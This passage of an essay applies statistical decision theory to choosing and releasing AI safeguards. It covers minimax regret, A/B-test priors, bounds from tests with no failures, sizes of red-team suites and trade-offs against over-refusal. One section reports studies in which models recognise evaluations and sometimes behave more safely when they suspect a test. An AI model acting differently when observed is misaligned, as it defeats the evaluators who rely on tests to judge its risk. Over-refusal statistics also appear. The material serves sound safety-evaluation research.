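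In 2016, Manski and Aleksey Tetenov compared the two approaches for a trial with 145 patients per treatment and an outcome of either success or failure. Under the simple rule of choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, the largest regret, or worst expected loss, was one success per hundred patients. Under a conventional one-sided test, it was five per hundred. The simple rule was wrong more often than the test when the new treatment was slightly worse, but those mistakes reduced the success rate only slightly.

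### How much weight a strict test implies

A developer may still consider adopting a bad candidate worse than missing a good one. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, distinguishes between Type I regret, the loss from adopting an inferior option, and Type II regret, the loss from rejecting a superior one. The decision-maker multiplies Type I regret by a factor K, then chooses the threshold that minimizes the larger of the maximum weighted Type I regret and the maximum Type II regret. These two maximums are equal at the chosen threshold.

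*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) lists the weights that would justify several common levels. The table applies these weights to the safeguard example and shows regret in percentage points before weighting.

| Weight on Type I regret (K) | Best α | Observed improvement needed | Largest Type I regret | Largest Type II regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
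| 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 102 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.007 | 0.67 |
| 970 | 0.01 | 1.86 | 0.001 | 1.01 |

Under this criterion, a developer that uses 0.05 is acting as if a given amount of harm from a bad candidate were 102 times as important as the same amount of benefit lost by rejecting a good one. The weight would be only 19 if each type of error carried a fixed loss. The weights differ because a test is most likely to permit a wrong adoption when the candidate is only slightly worse. Such errors make up most of the expected loss from wrong adoptions when the loss is fixed, but very little of it when the loss is proportional to the size of the difference. The developer should adopt the candidate after the observed one-point improvement unless its K is above about 31.

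Tetenov doubts that loss aversion could explain such large weights and offers another reason for strict tests. Drug companies and other proponents often know more about their product than the regulator does, and they may profit from approval even if the product is useless. If a trial costs $50,000 and approval is worth $1 million, a company with a useless product can expect to profit from running the trial whenever its chance of passing is above 5%. A regulator can deter it by keeping the Type I error rate below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor selling safeguards to an AI developer. It is less relevant to an internal team unless the team is rewarded for getting its candidates adopted and gains little from rejecting bad ones itself.

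Minimax regret also has weaknesses. It averages regret over all the samples the test might have produced, so it ignores how much regret varies between them. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this literature, describes an alternative by Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu that squares regret before averaging it, which penalises large regrets more heavily. The best rule then splits the population between the two options. For a z of 1.25, their formula assigns 96% to the candidate and 4% to the incumbent. Opocher doubts that a government would allocate a policy by lottery. An AI developer could easily route requests at random, but attackers could then retry until they reached the weaker safeguard.

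The criterion can also fail to give guidance. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) considers a decision-maker who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the level that the worst-off 5% fall below, instead of the average. If the outcomes of both options are known only from a sample, every decision rule, including rules that ignore the data, has the same maximum regret.

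### Evidence from eBay and Netflix

Internet companies have the records needed to estimate a prior. They run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version of a product or a new one, and large companies run thousands each year. The tests measure revenue, retention or some other outcome, so the value of a change depends directly on how much it affects that outcome.

In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, Goldberg and Johndrow (2017) estimated the distribution of true effects on revenue per user in A/B tests that eBay ran in 2016, using each test's estimated percentage change and its standard error. The distribution was centred at −0.02% and had much heavier tails than a normal curve, so unusually large effects were fairly common. They then looked for the cut-off with the highest expected revenue. For a typical standard error of 0.3 percentage points, this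 cut-off was an observed increase of 0.04%, equivalent to a one-sided significance level of 0.45.

Retesting doesn't justify a level of 0.05 if a company combines all the evidence on a feature instead of judging each test separately. Teams at eBay often modify a feature that fails its test and try again, which gives a useless feature several chances to pass. Ninety-nine per cent of features had no more than nine tests, and dividing 0.45 by nine, as in a Bonferroni correction, gives exactly 0.05. But when Goldberg and Johndrow pooled all the tests of each feature, assuming that the modifications made no difference, the best level was 0.46.

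Sudijono and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at Netflix. They estimated normal priors from three groups of past experiments and examined one group in detail, assuming five million users per test. With no switching cost, the best significance level was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In simulations, the conventional rule of 1.96 standard errors (a one-sided level of 0.025) lost up to nearly 80% of the possible returns. The loss at a one-sided level of 0.05 would be somewhat smaller.

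Sudijono and colleagues then asked what would make 0.05 the best level. Launching a change would have to cost about nine times the size of the average effect in the prior, which they estimated as roughly a year's work by several engineers or data scientists. They considered this realistic for some ideas but not others. Alternatively, Netflix would have to weight losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Either factor alone has to be extreme to justify 0.05, but they acknowledge that a combination of costs, loss aversion and a pessimistic prior could do so.

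These results are calculated from fitted models, so they don't show what happened when a company changed its threshold. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, came closer by applying different rules to data from 123 past Netflix tests. Under the existing rule, Netflix launched the version with the largest statistically significant gain on a proxy metric, a quick measure that stands in for the long-term business goal. One alternative used a new proxy. Another was to launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy if its gain on either proxy was significant.

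A simple comparison of past results would have favoured rules that pick versions that did well by chance, so Chou and colleagues split the users in each test into groups. They used the rule to choose a version based on all but one group, measured that version's effect in the remaining group, and repeated this for every group. By this measure, the either-proxy rule would have increased the total gain on the long-term goal by about 33%.

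The p-value for that increase was between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the number of groups. Netflix adopted the rule anyway because the potential gain was large and the change took little effort, which is the same reasoning used to calculate a threshold. The study is weaker evidence for relaxing the threshold itself, because all three rules still required statistical significance and differed mainly in the metric they used. Chou and colleagues note that companies could use the same method to compare significance levels.

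### The case for a stricter level

Ron Kohavi wants companies to use stricter thresholds for A/B tests. In *False Positives in A/B Tests*, Kohavi and Chen (2024) point out that most experiments fail to improve the main metrics, and that success rates are most commonly about 10% to 20%. At such rates, many results that pass at 0.05 are false positives. Kohavi (2022) estimated that 22% of significant improvements are false at companies where one idea in ten succeeds, such as Booking.com and Netflix, and 5.9% at Microsoft, where one in three does. These figures assume 80% power and a 2.5% chance that a change with no effect passes.

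Kohavi and Chen argue that false positives are expensive in many kinds of software. They recommend extending selected experiments to collect more data before deciding, instead of relying only on a stricter cut-off. The extra data reduces false positives and increases power for a small increase in running time.

Sudijono and colleagues reply that most false positives have small effects. They take more seriously the concern that a company will build later ideas on a false discovery, and they propose two thresholds to address it. A company can launch a change when the expected gain is positive, and invest in follow-up ideas only when the evidence meets a higher standard. They add that researchers have barely studied how much false positives slow later innovation, so neither side can reliably estimate the size of this effect.

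The two sides also have different candidates in mind. Kohavi and Chen describe ideas as succeeding or failing, while in the eBay and Netflix models every change has some effect, good or bad. Suppose that 90% of candidate safeguards do nothing, 10% lower the attack success rate by two points, and switching is worthwhile only if the expected reduction exceeds half a point. The best significance level is then 0.046, very close to the conventional 0.05. After an observed improvement of one point, the expected reduction is 0.2 points, so the developer should keep the incumbent. With the same data and the same half-point minimum, the normal prior favored switching.

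However, if switching required no resources, a developer with this all-or-nothing prior should adopt every candidate, since none can do harm. To justify a strict level, the developer therefore needs evidence that useless changes take substantial resources to adopt and maintain, as well as a high share of false positives.

### Applying this to AI safeguards

An AI developer that has tested many safeguards can estimate a prior in the same way. Suppose its last 40 candidates had an average measured improvement of −0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.28 points, and each test had a standard error of 0.8 points. Subtracting the variance due to test noise from the total variance gives 1.28² − 0.8² ≈ 1, so the true improvements have a standard deviation of about one point. The example above uses these numbers.

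With only forty candidates, the standard error of their average is 0.2 points, so a prior mean of −0.4 would also fit the record. After a one-point improvement, the developer should keep the incumbent if the prior mean is below −0.28, so its decision to adopt depends on a number it can't estimate precisely. The developer would do better to collect more data than to rely on a p-value of 0.106 being slightly below a cut-off of 0.12.

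The record must also include failed candidates. A developer that kept only results from adopted safeguards would overestimate the prior mean and set the threshold too low. Old results can mislead too, because attackers change their methods and improvements become harder to find as the incumbent gets better. Sudijono and colleagues suggest using minimax regret or a conventional test for a candidate unlike any in the record.

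A more serious difference is that an A/B test measures what real users do, while a safeguard test uses prompts that someone has collected or written. Chou and colleagues give clickbait as an example of a misleading metric. Engaged users may be more likely to keep their subscriptions, but a change that only attracts more clicks won't make them stay. Likewise, a safeguard may learn to recognise the style of the test prompts without stopping the attacks that cause harm.

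Opocher describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye on how the minimax-regret rule changes with the mismatch between test prompts and real attacks. Suppose the true effect on real attacks may differ from the true effect on test prompts by up to b points in either direction. If b is no more than about 1.25 standard errors, or one point in the safeguard example, the developer should still choose the safeguard with the better score. If b is two points, the rule is to adopt the candidate with only 77% probability after a one-point improvement. If the real effect could be anything, the rule is to toss a coin, whatever the test result. Testing more prompts would reduce the noise in the score but not the mismatch between the score and the harm.

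The consequences of a mistake may also be harder to undo. If a new feature lowers revenue, the company can withdraw it and limit the loss to a few weeks of sales. A developer can withdraw a weak safeguard, but it can't retrieve the harmful answers that people have already obtained. If it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model either. The expected loss from adopting a worse candidate should therefore include the harm done before the developer notices the problem and any later harm it can't prevent.

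## Thresholds for rare and severe harms

For the most severe harms, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, a developer hopes that a test will produce no failures. If neither safeguard fails on any prompt, the calculations for the attack success rate don't work, because the estimated difference and its standard error are both zero and z is undefined. Instead, the developer has to work out how high the harm rate could still be after a test with no failures, and how many prompts without a failure would justify a release.

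### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each prompt has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, independently of the others. The probability of no harmful answers in n prompts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

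Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed zero mortality in their series of operations. A tester can also compare the bound with a tolerance fixed in advance. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, ran a fault detector on 20 fault-free components of a simulated system and got no false detections. The upper bound on the false detection rate was 13.9%, below their tolerance of 20%.

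The bound is less useful for choosing between two options. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses contrast agents, which radiologists use to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The upper bound for the new agent is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, so a hospital would keep the old agent if it relied on the bound and switch if it relied on the observed rate of zero.

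Winkler and his co-authors start instead from a prior distribution centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After 167 clean patients, the expected risk is 0.022%, which favours the new agent. This answer depends heavily on the prior because a clean result contains little information. After ten clean trials, even the standard priors meant to express ignorance give upper 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 24%.

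### Kaur's threshold

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean prompts a developer needs from the losses and the prior odds. She compares an elevated harm rate, p, with half that rate, which she treats as acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Λ is the probability of a clean result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, so a clean result is very weak evidence of safety.

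Let L be the loss ratio, here the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and let O be the prior odds that the risk is elevated. By the general likelihood-ratio rule, the developer should release the model if the odds of elevated risk after the test are no higher than 1/L. Those odds are O × Λ, so the clean result has to satisfy

Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O).

At a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, Λ must be 0.01 or less. The table gives the number of clean prompts required at this loss ratio and two others.

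| Elevated harm rate | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 | 2,743 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 27,611 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 276,290 |

The number of prompts required grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm but only with the logarithm of the loss ratio. If the harm is ten times rarer, the test requires ten times as many prompts. Making the harm ten times worse adds only a fixed number of prompts, which is 457 at a harm rate of 1 in 100.

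Kaur's null hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable. A conventional test of that hypothesis would have the same flaw as the no-detected-harm rule, since ten clean prompts would lead to a release. Her threshold avoids this because ten clean prompts leave Λ at 0.95 even when the elevated rate is 1 in 100. A small test therefore can't justify a release unless the developer already considers elevated risk very unlikely.

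### Which rate counts as acceptable

The sample sizes in the table show how strong a clean result would be, but not how likely an acceptable model is to produce one. When the elevated rate is 1 in 100, Kaur's acceptable model still gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 200. It would get through 915 prompts without a failure only about 1% of the time, so a developer that insisted on a clean test would delay about 99% of acceptable models.

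It could run a longer test that allows some failures. With 5,000 prompts, the same likelihood-ratio threshold allows up to 29 harmful answers, and an acceptable model would pass about 82% of the time. That may be sensible for mildly offensive answers. But few developers would release a model that gave weapon instructions 29 times, so for severe harms the rate they consider acceptable is probably lower than half the elevated rate. The next table keeps the elevated rate at 1 in 100 and the loss ratio at 100, and varies the acceptable rate.

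| Acceptable harm rate | Clean prompts needed | Chance that an acceptable model gives a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 915 | 1% |
| 1 in 400 | 611 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 509 | 60% |
| Zero | 459 | 100% |

The last row is close to the problem in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They want to show that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than some safety threshold. Their test puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100 and a significance level of 0.05, this takes 299 trials without a success.

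The two approaches agree when only a rate of zero is acceptable. An acceptable model then always produces a clean result, so the likelihood ratio is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is also the p-value in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's kind of test. With even prior odds, the significance level should therefore be 0.05 if the loss ratio is 20 and 0.01 if it is 100.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence as it accumulates and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. For testing several capabilities at once, they offer corrections that include Bonferroni's. With ten capabilities, it lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 and raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 299 to 528. This protects the public by making a claim of safety harder to establish,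 whereas the correction in OpenAI's GPT-4 study made a warning harder to establish.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little data for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims.

### The size of existing test suites

Kaur checked whether eight widely used test suites have enough prompts to detect rare harms. If a model's true harm rate is 1 in 100, seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, below 5%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, meeting this standard takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with that rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1 in 100, AdvBench is large enough for a loss ratio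 of 10 but not 100.

Comparing two models takes even more data. If each model gets a separate set of prompts, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% at a one-sided significance level of 0.05. The eight suites give a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the same fall.

The audit assesses the suites only by size, using harm rates that Kaur assumed. It probably overrates the largest suite, SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions and is not designed to elicit harmful answers. Another of the eight suites, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that measure over-refusal.

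For rare harms, one harmful answer is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If the elevated rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the odds that the model has that rate by less than 3%, while one harmful answer nearly doubles them. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the clean result is the stronger evidence. One harmful answer in 520 prompts would then favour the acceptable rate, because a model with the elevated rate would produce about five on average.

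### Better attacks instead of more prompts

A developer can also get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If three independent campaigns all fail, the ratio falls below 0.01, which is enough for a loss ratio of 100 at even odds. All three would fail against an acceptable model 73% of the time.

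A procedure is informative only if it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, so a high attack success rate is not enough. If the attackers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns lower the likelihood ratio only to 0.13. If they succeed equally often against both, their failure is no evidence of safety.

To use this method, a developer has to know both success rates. It can measure the first on a reference model that definitely has the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish their own attacks' success rates against them. The second rate, against acceptable models, is harder to estimate. The developer must also count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because an expert bases each new prompt on the answers to earlier ones.

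### Weak assumptions

Prompts in a test suite are rarely independent. If they come in families of 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the usual correction divides the effective sample size by 3.4, so the developer needs about 3,100 prompts instead of 915. Kaur describes this correction as a rough guide when failures are rare, but dependence always makes a result with no failures weaker evidence.

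For AI agents, the risk also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a test, published by Phuong and colleagues in 2024, in which an agent failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. Suppose a decision-maker wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The 40 failures support this claim for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

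The harm rate a developer chooses to call elevated can matter more than either problem. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the 915-prompt test 40% of the time. If it received a million similar requests, it would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular suite, were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 queries from real users. Most of these queries were ordinary requests, so the comparison does not measure how much the suites differ from real attacks, which matter more for severe harms.

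Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to close this gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for one form of cheating, where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a confidence bound does not cover.

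Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, suspecting a test did not consistently change what the models did, although one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

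Kaur's calculation can be invalid even if the model recognises only some of the test prompts. Suppose a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 recognises half of the prompts and behaves safely on those. Its failure rate in the test is 1 in 200, the same as the acceptable model's, so a clean result doesn't help distinguish the two. If it recognises 80% of the prompts, a clean result on 915 of them is about 16 times as probable for this model as for the acceptable one. The developer would then release the model because of a result that is evidence of elevated risk, and adding prompts would make the mistake worse.

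### When the loss ratio is enormous

A developer or regulator might set the loss ratio for a possible pandemic at a million, or make it infinite. An infinite ratio would forbid every release, regardless of the evidence. A large finite ratio is less restrictive than it seems, because raising it from 100 to a million only triples the number of clean prompts required. The rarity of such harms is a greater obstacle. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100,000, even a loss ratio of 100 requires 921,028 clean prompts, and Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an example of the largest feasible test.

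A developer should first check that it has included the loss from delay. When it replaces one safeguard with another, either decision can lead to the same severe harm. Suppose the incumbent lets through 9 dangerous attacks in 10,000, and the candidate lets through either 10 or 5. Wrongly adopting the candidate adds one successful attack per 10,000, while wrongly keeping the incumbent allows four that the candidate would have stopped. The loss ratio is therefore 1/4, however severe each attack is. At even prior odds, a test in which no attacks succeed, however short, is enough to justify adopting the candidate. Very large loss ratios make more sense for a new capability, where waiting avoids the harm altogether.

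Other evidence that lowers the prior odds from even to 1 in 100 has the same effect as 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and the same effect as 921,028 when it is 1 in 100,000. This is why Kaur wants developers to rely on evidence other than test suites for the rarest harms. Such evidence could come from the record of similar systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how assessors of safety-critical software can combine this record with failure-free test runs, while allowing for possible dependence between the runs.

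Another argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. The UK AI Security Institute considers this a good argument for models with low capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it can't do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a model can do at least that much, and that real use may bring out more capability than the test did.

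The developer can also learn more from the prompts it already has. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability, however small, that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to much larger numbers of prompts. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy would help a developer decide whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, but it is too low to distinguish an elevated rate from half that rate. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

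If the evidence is still too weak, the developer can restrict access. Restricting access lowers the loss ratio only if it prevents a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Releasing a model to a random 1% of users cuts both by about the same proportion, so the ratio stays roughly the same. Releasing it to vetted biologists could preserve much of the scientific benefit while excluding most of the people likely to misuse it. If this lowers the loss ratio from 10,000 to 100, the number of clean prompts needed at an elevated rate of 1 in 100 falls from 1,829 to 915. The developer can then study how the model behaves in real use, although a clean record with vetted biologists is weak evidence about how it would respond to determined attackers.

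## Putting several metrics into one loss

If a candidate safeguard blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, the developer has to decide whether the gain justifies the side effect. This requires an exchange rate, the number of wrongful refusals that are as bad as one successful attack. The developer can then combine the changes in both metrics into one net gain with one standard error.

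### Adding over-refusal to the example

The developer also runs both safeguards on 2,000 harmless prompts. The candidate refuses 23 prompts that the incumbent answers and answers 13 that the incumbent refuses. The over-refusal rate therefore rises by 10/2,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The standard error, calculated as for the attacks, is 0.3 points.

The rise in refusals is 1.67 standard errors above zero. Its one-sided p-value is 0.048 under the normal approximation and 0.066 in the exact test. The fall in attack success has a p-value of 0.106. These numbers don't show whether the fall in attack success justifies the extra refusals.

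The 0.5-point rise in over-refusal can't simply be subtracted from the one-point fall in attack success, because the first is a share of harmless requests and the second is a share of attacks, which are usually far rarer. If a million requests contain 100 attacks, these changes mean one fewer successful attack and about 5,000 more wrongful refusals. The estimates therefore favour adoption only if preventing one successful attack matters more than avoiding about 5,000 wrongful refusals.

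In general, let a be the share of requests that are attacks, g the fall in the attack success rate, r the rise in the over-refusal rate, and V the number of wrongful refusals that are as bad as one successful attack. The net gain per request, measured in refusals avoided, is

aVg − (1 − a)r.

This is positive when V is greater than (1 − a)r/(ag), the break-even value.

If the developer sets V at 10,000, the candidate gains 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 per million requests. The standard error of the attack estimate is 0.8 points, or 0.8 attacks per million requests, which is worth 8,000 refusals. The standard error of the refusal estimate is 0.3 points, or 3,000 refusals. The two estimates come from separate sets of prompts, so the developer can reasonably assume that their errors are independent and add the variances:

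√(8,000² + 3,000²) = 8,544.

The estimated net gain is 5,000/8,544 = 0.59 standard errors above zero (one-sided p = 0.28). A developer that minimises its largest regret and weights both kinds of regret equally would adopt the candidate because the estimate is positive.

A developer that uses the prior from its record of earlier candidates should be more cautious, because after observing a one-point improvement it expects a true improvement of only 0.53 points. If it leaves the refusal estimate unadjusted, the break-even value of V rises from 5,000 to about 9,400, so a V of 10,000 is barely enough. The earlier calculation with this prior used a switching cost of half a point, which equals 5,000 refusals per million requests when V is 10,000.

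The combined standard error also shows where more data would help most. At this V, the attack estimate contributes 88% of the variance. Running 1,600 more adversarial prompts would cut the standard error from 8,544 to about 6,400, while 2,000 more harmless prompts would cut it only to about 8,300.

### What makes the exchange rate uncertain

The developer rarely knows how common attacks are, because attackers disguise their requests and monitoring may miss successful attacks. In the next table, the test results are fixed and only the number of attacks varies.

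| Attacks per million requests | Successful attacks prevented | Extra wrongful refusals | Break-even value of one attack, in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,950 | 50 |

The standard error of the net gain does not include this uncertainty, and testing more prompts won't reduce it.

The count of 5,000 refusals also depends on how closely the 2,000 harmless prompts resemble real requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports consistently higher over-refusal on XSTest, which contains more ambiguous prompts, than on Open Assistant. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model whose only safeguard was a prompt priming it to refuse failed to answer 39% of one set of harmless prompts and 86% of another. If only one request in ten resembled the developer's test prompts and the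 candidate treated the rest as the incumbent does, the candidate would cause 500 extra refusals per million requests instead of 5,000.

Errors in the other direction are possible too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors so that each should flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated set. On prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was protecting.

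The developer can't avoid the problem by measuring only over-refusal or only compliance with harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes an audit of 21 models in which the two rates had a correlation of almost zero (−0.03). One model refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. Tightening a single filter usually raises refusals and lowers attack success, but this relationship doesn't hold across different models.

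Some metrics do not share a unit. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure three aspects of a model's dangerous capabilities. The hazardous knowledge entry is a score on a statistical scale of ability, the resistance to attack entry is a score from a grading rubric, and the harm entry combines a percentage with another rubric score. They argue that adding these numbers would be meaningless and report them as a profile. They are right about the raw scores, but a developer choosing between two models with different profiles still has to weigh one entry against another. It can do this more sensibly if it first estimates the number and severity of real harms that each entry implies.

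Overlapping metrics can count the same harm twice. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2011) describes a numerical benefit-risk model for Drug X, a hypothetical arthritis drug. Three of the drug's benefits are the shares of patients who improve by at least 20%, 50% and 70% on a standard scale, which the assessors weighted at 40, 70 and 100. A patient who improves by 70% counts towards all three, so that patient contributes a weight of 210 instead of 100. The facilitator asked whether to reduce the total, but the assessors kept it because they thought relieving symptoms deserved about twice the weight of preventing joint damage. A developer that adds up scores from three jailbreak benchmarks with similar prompts should also check whether their combined weight is what it intended.

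The formula for the net gain also assumes that losses add up, so that two successful attacks are twice as bad as one. This fails if attackers can retry. At a success rate of 10% per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. At 9%, the chance is still 99.1%. If one success gives such an attacker everything they need, the candidate's one-point improvement prevents far less harm than the formula implies. Refusals may not add up either, because a user might tolerate one refusal but leave after ten.

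Attacks and refusals also harm different people. Drug regulators have a similar problem when a medicine affects people who never take it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) includes disease transmission in the assessment of vaccines, and misuse by other people in the assessment of opioids. A developer that surveyed only its own users would learn how much refusals annoy them, but little about how attacks harm other people.

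Finally, a metric may not track the harm it stands for. Tehabsim and colleagues checked two standard sets of attack labels by hand and found that the labels did not reliably indicate actionable harm. If only one in five "successful" attacks in the developer's test produced an answer that someone could use, the candidate would prevent one usable answer in five million requests. To break even, a usable answer would then have to be as bad as 25,000 refusals.

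### Ways to obtain weights

One approach is to express every loss in money. Suppose a wrongful refusal wastes three minutes of a user's time, worth $1 at $20 an hour. The extra refusals then cost $5,000 per million requests, so the developer should adopt the candidate if the average successful attack causes more than $5,000 of harm. If the candidate also adds $500 of computing per million requests, the break-even harm rises to $5,500. The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers added 23% to computing costs, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

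The average harm from an attack is much harder to estimate. If 999 successful attacks in 1,000 cause no harm and the other causes $10 million in damage, the average is $10,000. The decision then depends on a one-in-1,000 probability, which the developer can hardly measure.

Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as less. Two of the four methods presented at a 2007 Office of Health Economics (OHE) workshop in London on drug benefits and risks measured health effects this way. A common unit makes different decisions comparable. The weights in the EMA tests don't, because each of the five models had its own scales. QALYs are suitable for measuring the harm from attacks that lead to injury or death, but the harm from leaving a chemistry question unanswered is hard to express in them.

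Swing weighting, the method in the EMA tests, needs no common unit. The assessors set a worst and a best point on each scale, then compared how much they cared about the difference between worst and best on each one. They gave the difference they cared about most a weight of 100 and scored the others against it.

In the safeguard example, an official might give a weight of 100 to cutting attack success from 10% to 5%, and a weight of 50 to cutting over-refusal from 5% to zero. Each percentage point of attack success is then worth 20 and each point of over-refusal 10. The candidate gains 20 and loses 5, so these weights favour it. But the official should check what the weights imply for individual attacks and refusals. If there are 100 attacks per million requests, the first change prevents five successful attacks and the second prevents 50,000 refusals. The official has therefore treated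 one successful attack as being as bad as 20,000 refusals, perhaps without realising it.

The weights for Drug X have a similar hidden implication. The scale for deaths runs from 0% to 3% of patients, and the one for a 70% improvement runs from 0% to 100%. The assessors judged the two swings about equal, after some difficulty. If both scales are linear, one death is as bad as 33 patients missing out on that improvement. But a patient who achieves it also counts towards the two lower levels of improvement, so the complete model treats one death as equivalent to only 16 patients missing out. The assessors might have defended that number, but they weren't shown it in the questions they answered.

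Scales need not be linear. In the Drug X model, a new-cancer rate of zero scores 100, 0.5% scores 50, 1% scores 20 and 2% or more scores zero. The first half a percentage point lowers the score as much as all further increases together. A developer could use a similar curve for refusals if it thought the first few would do the most harm, or the opposite curve if it thought users would tolerate a few refusals but abandon the product if there were many.

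A third method is to ask people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Someone who would accept 5,000 refusals to prevent one attack, but not 20,000, has a V between those numbers. Drug regulators are drafting common rules for such studies. The November 2025 draft, which the FDA has published as *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, covers how patients trade benefits against risks and how much they value each part of a combined outcome. It warns against replacing patients' preferences with those of health professionals, since the two may differ. The final version is due in 2027, according to ISPOR's *ICH E22*.

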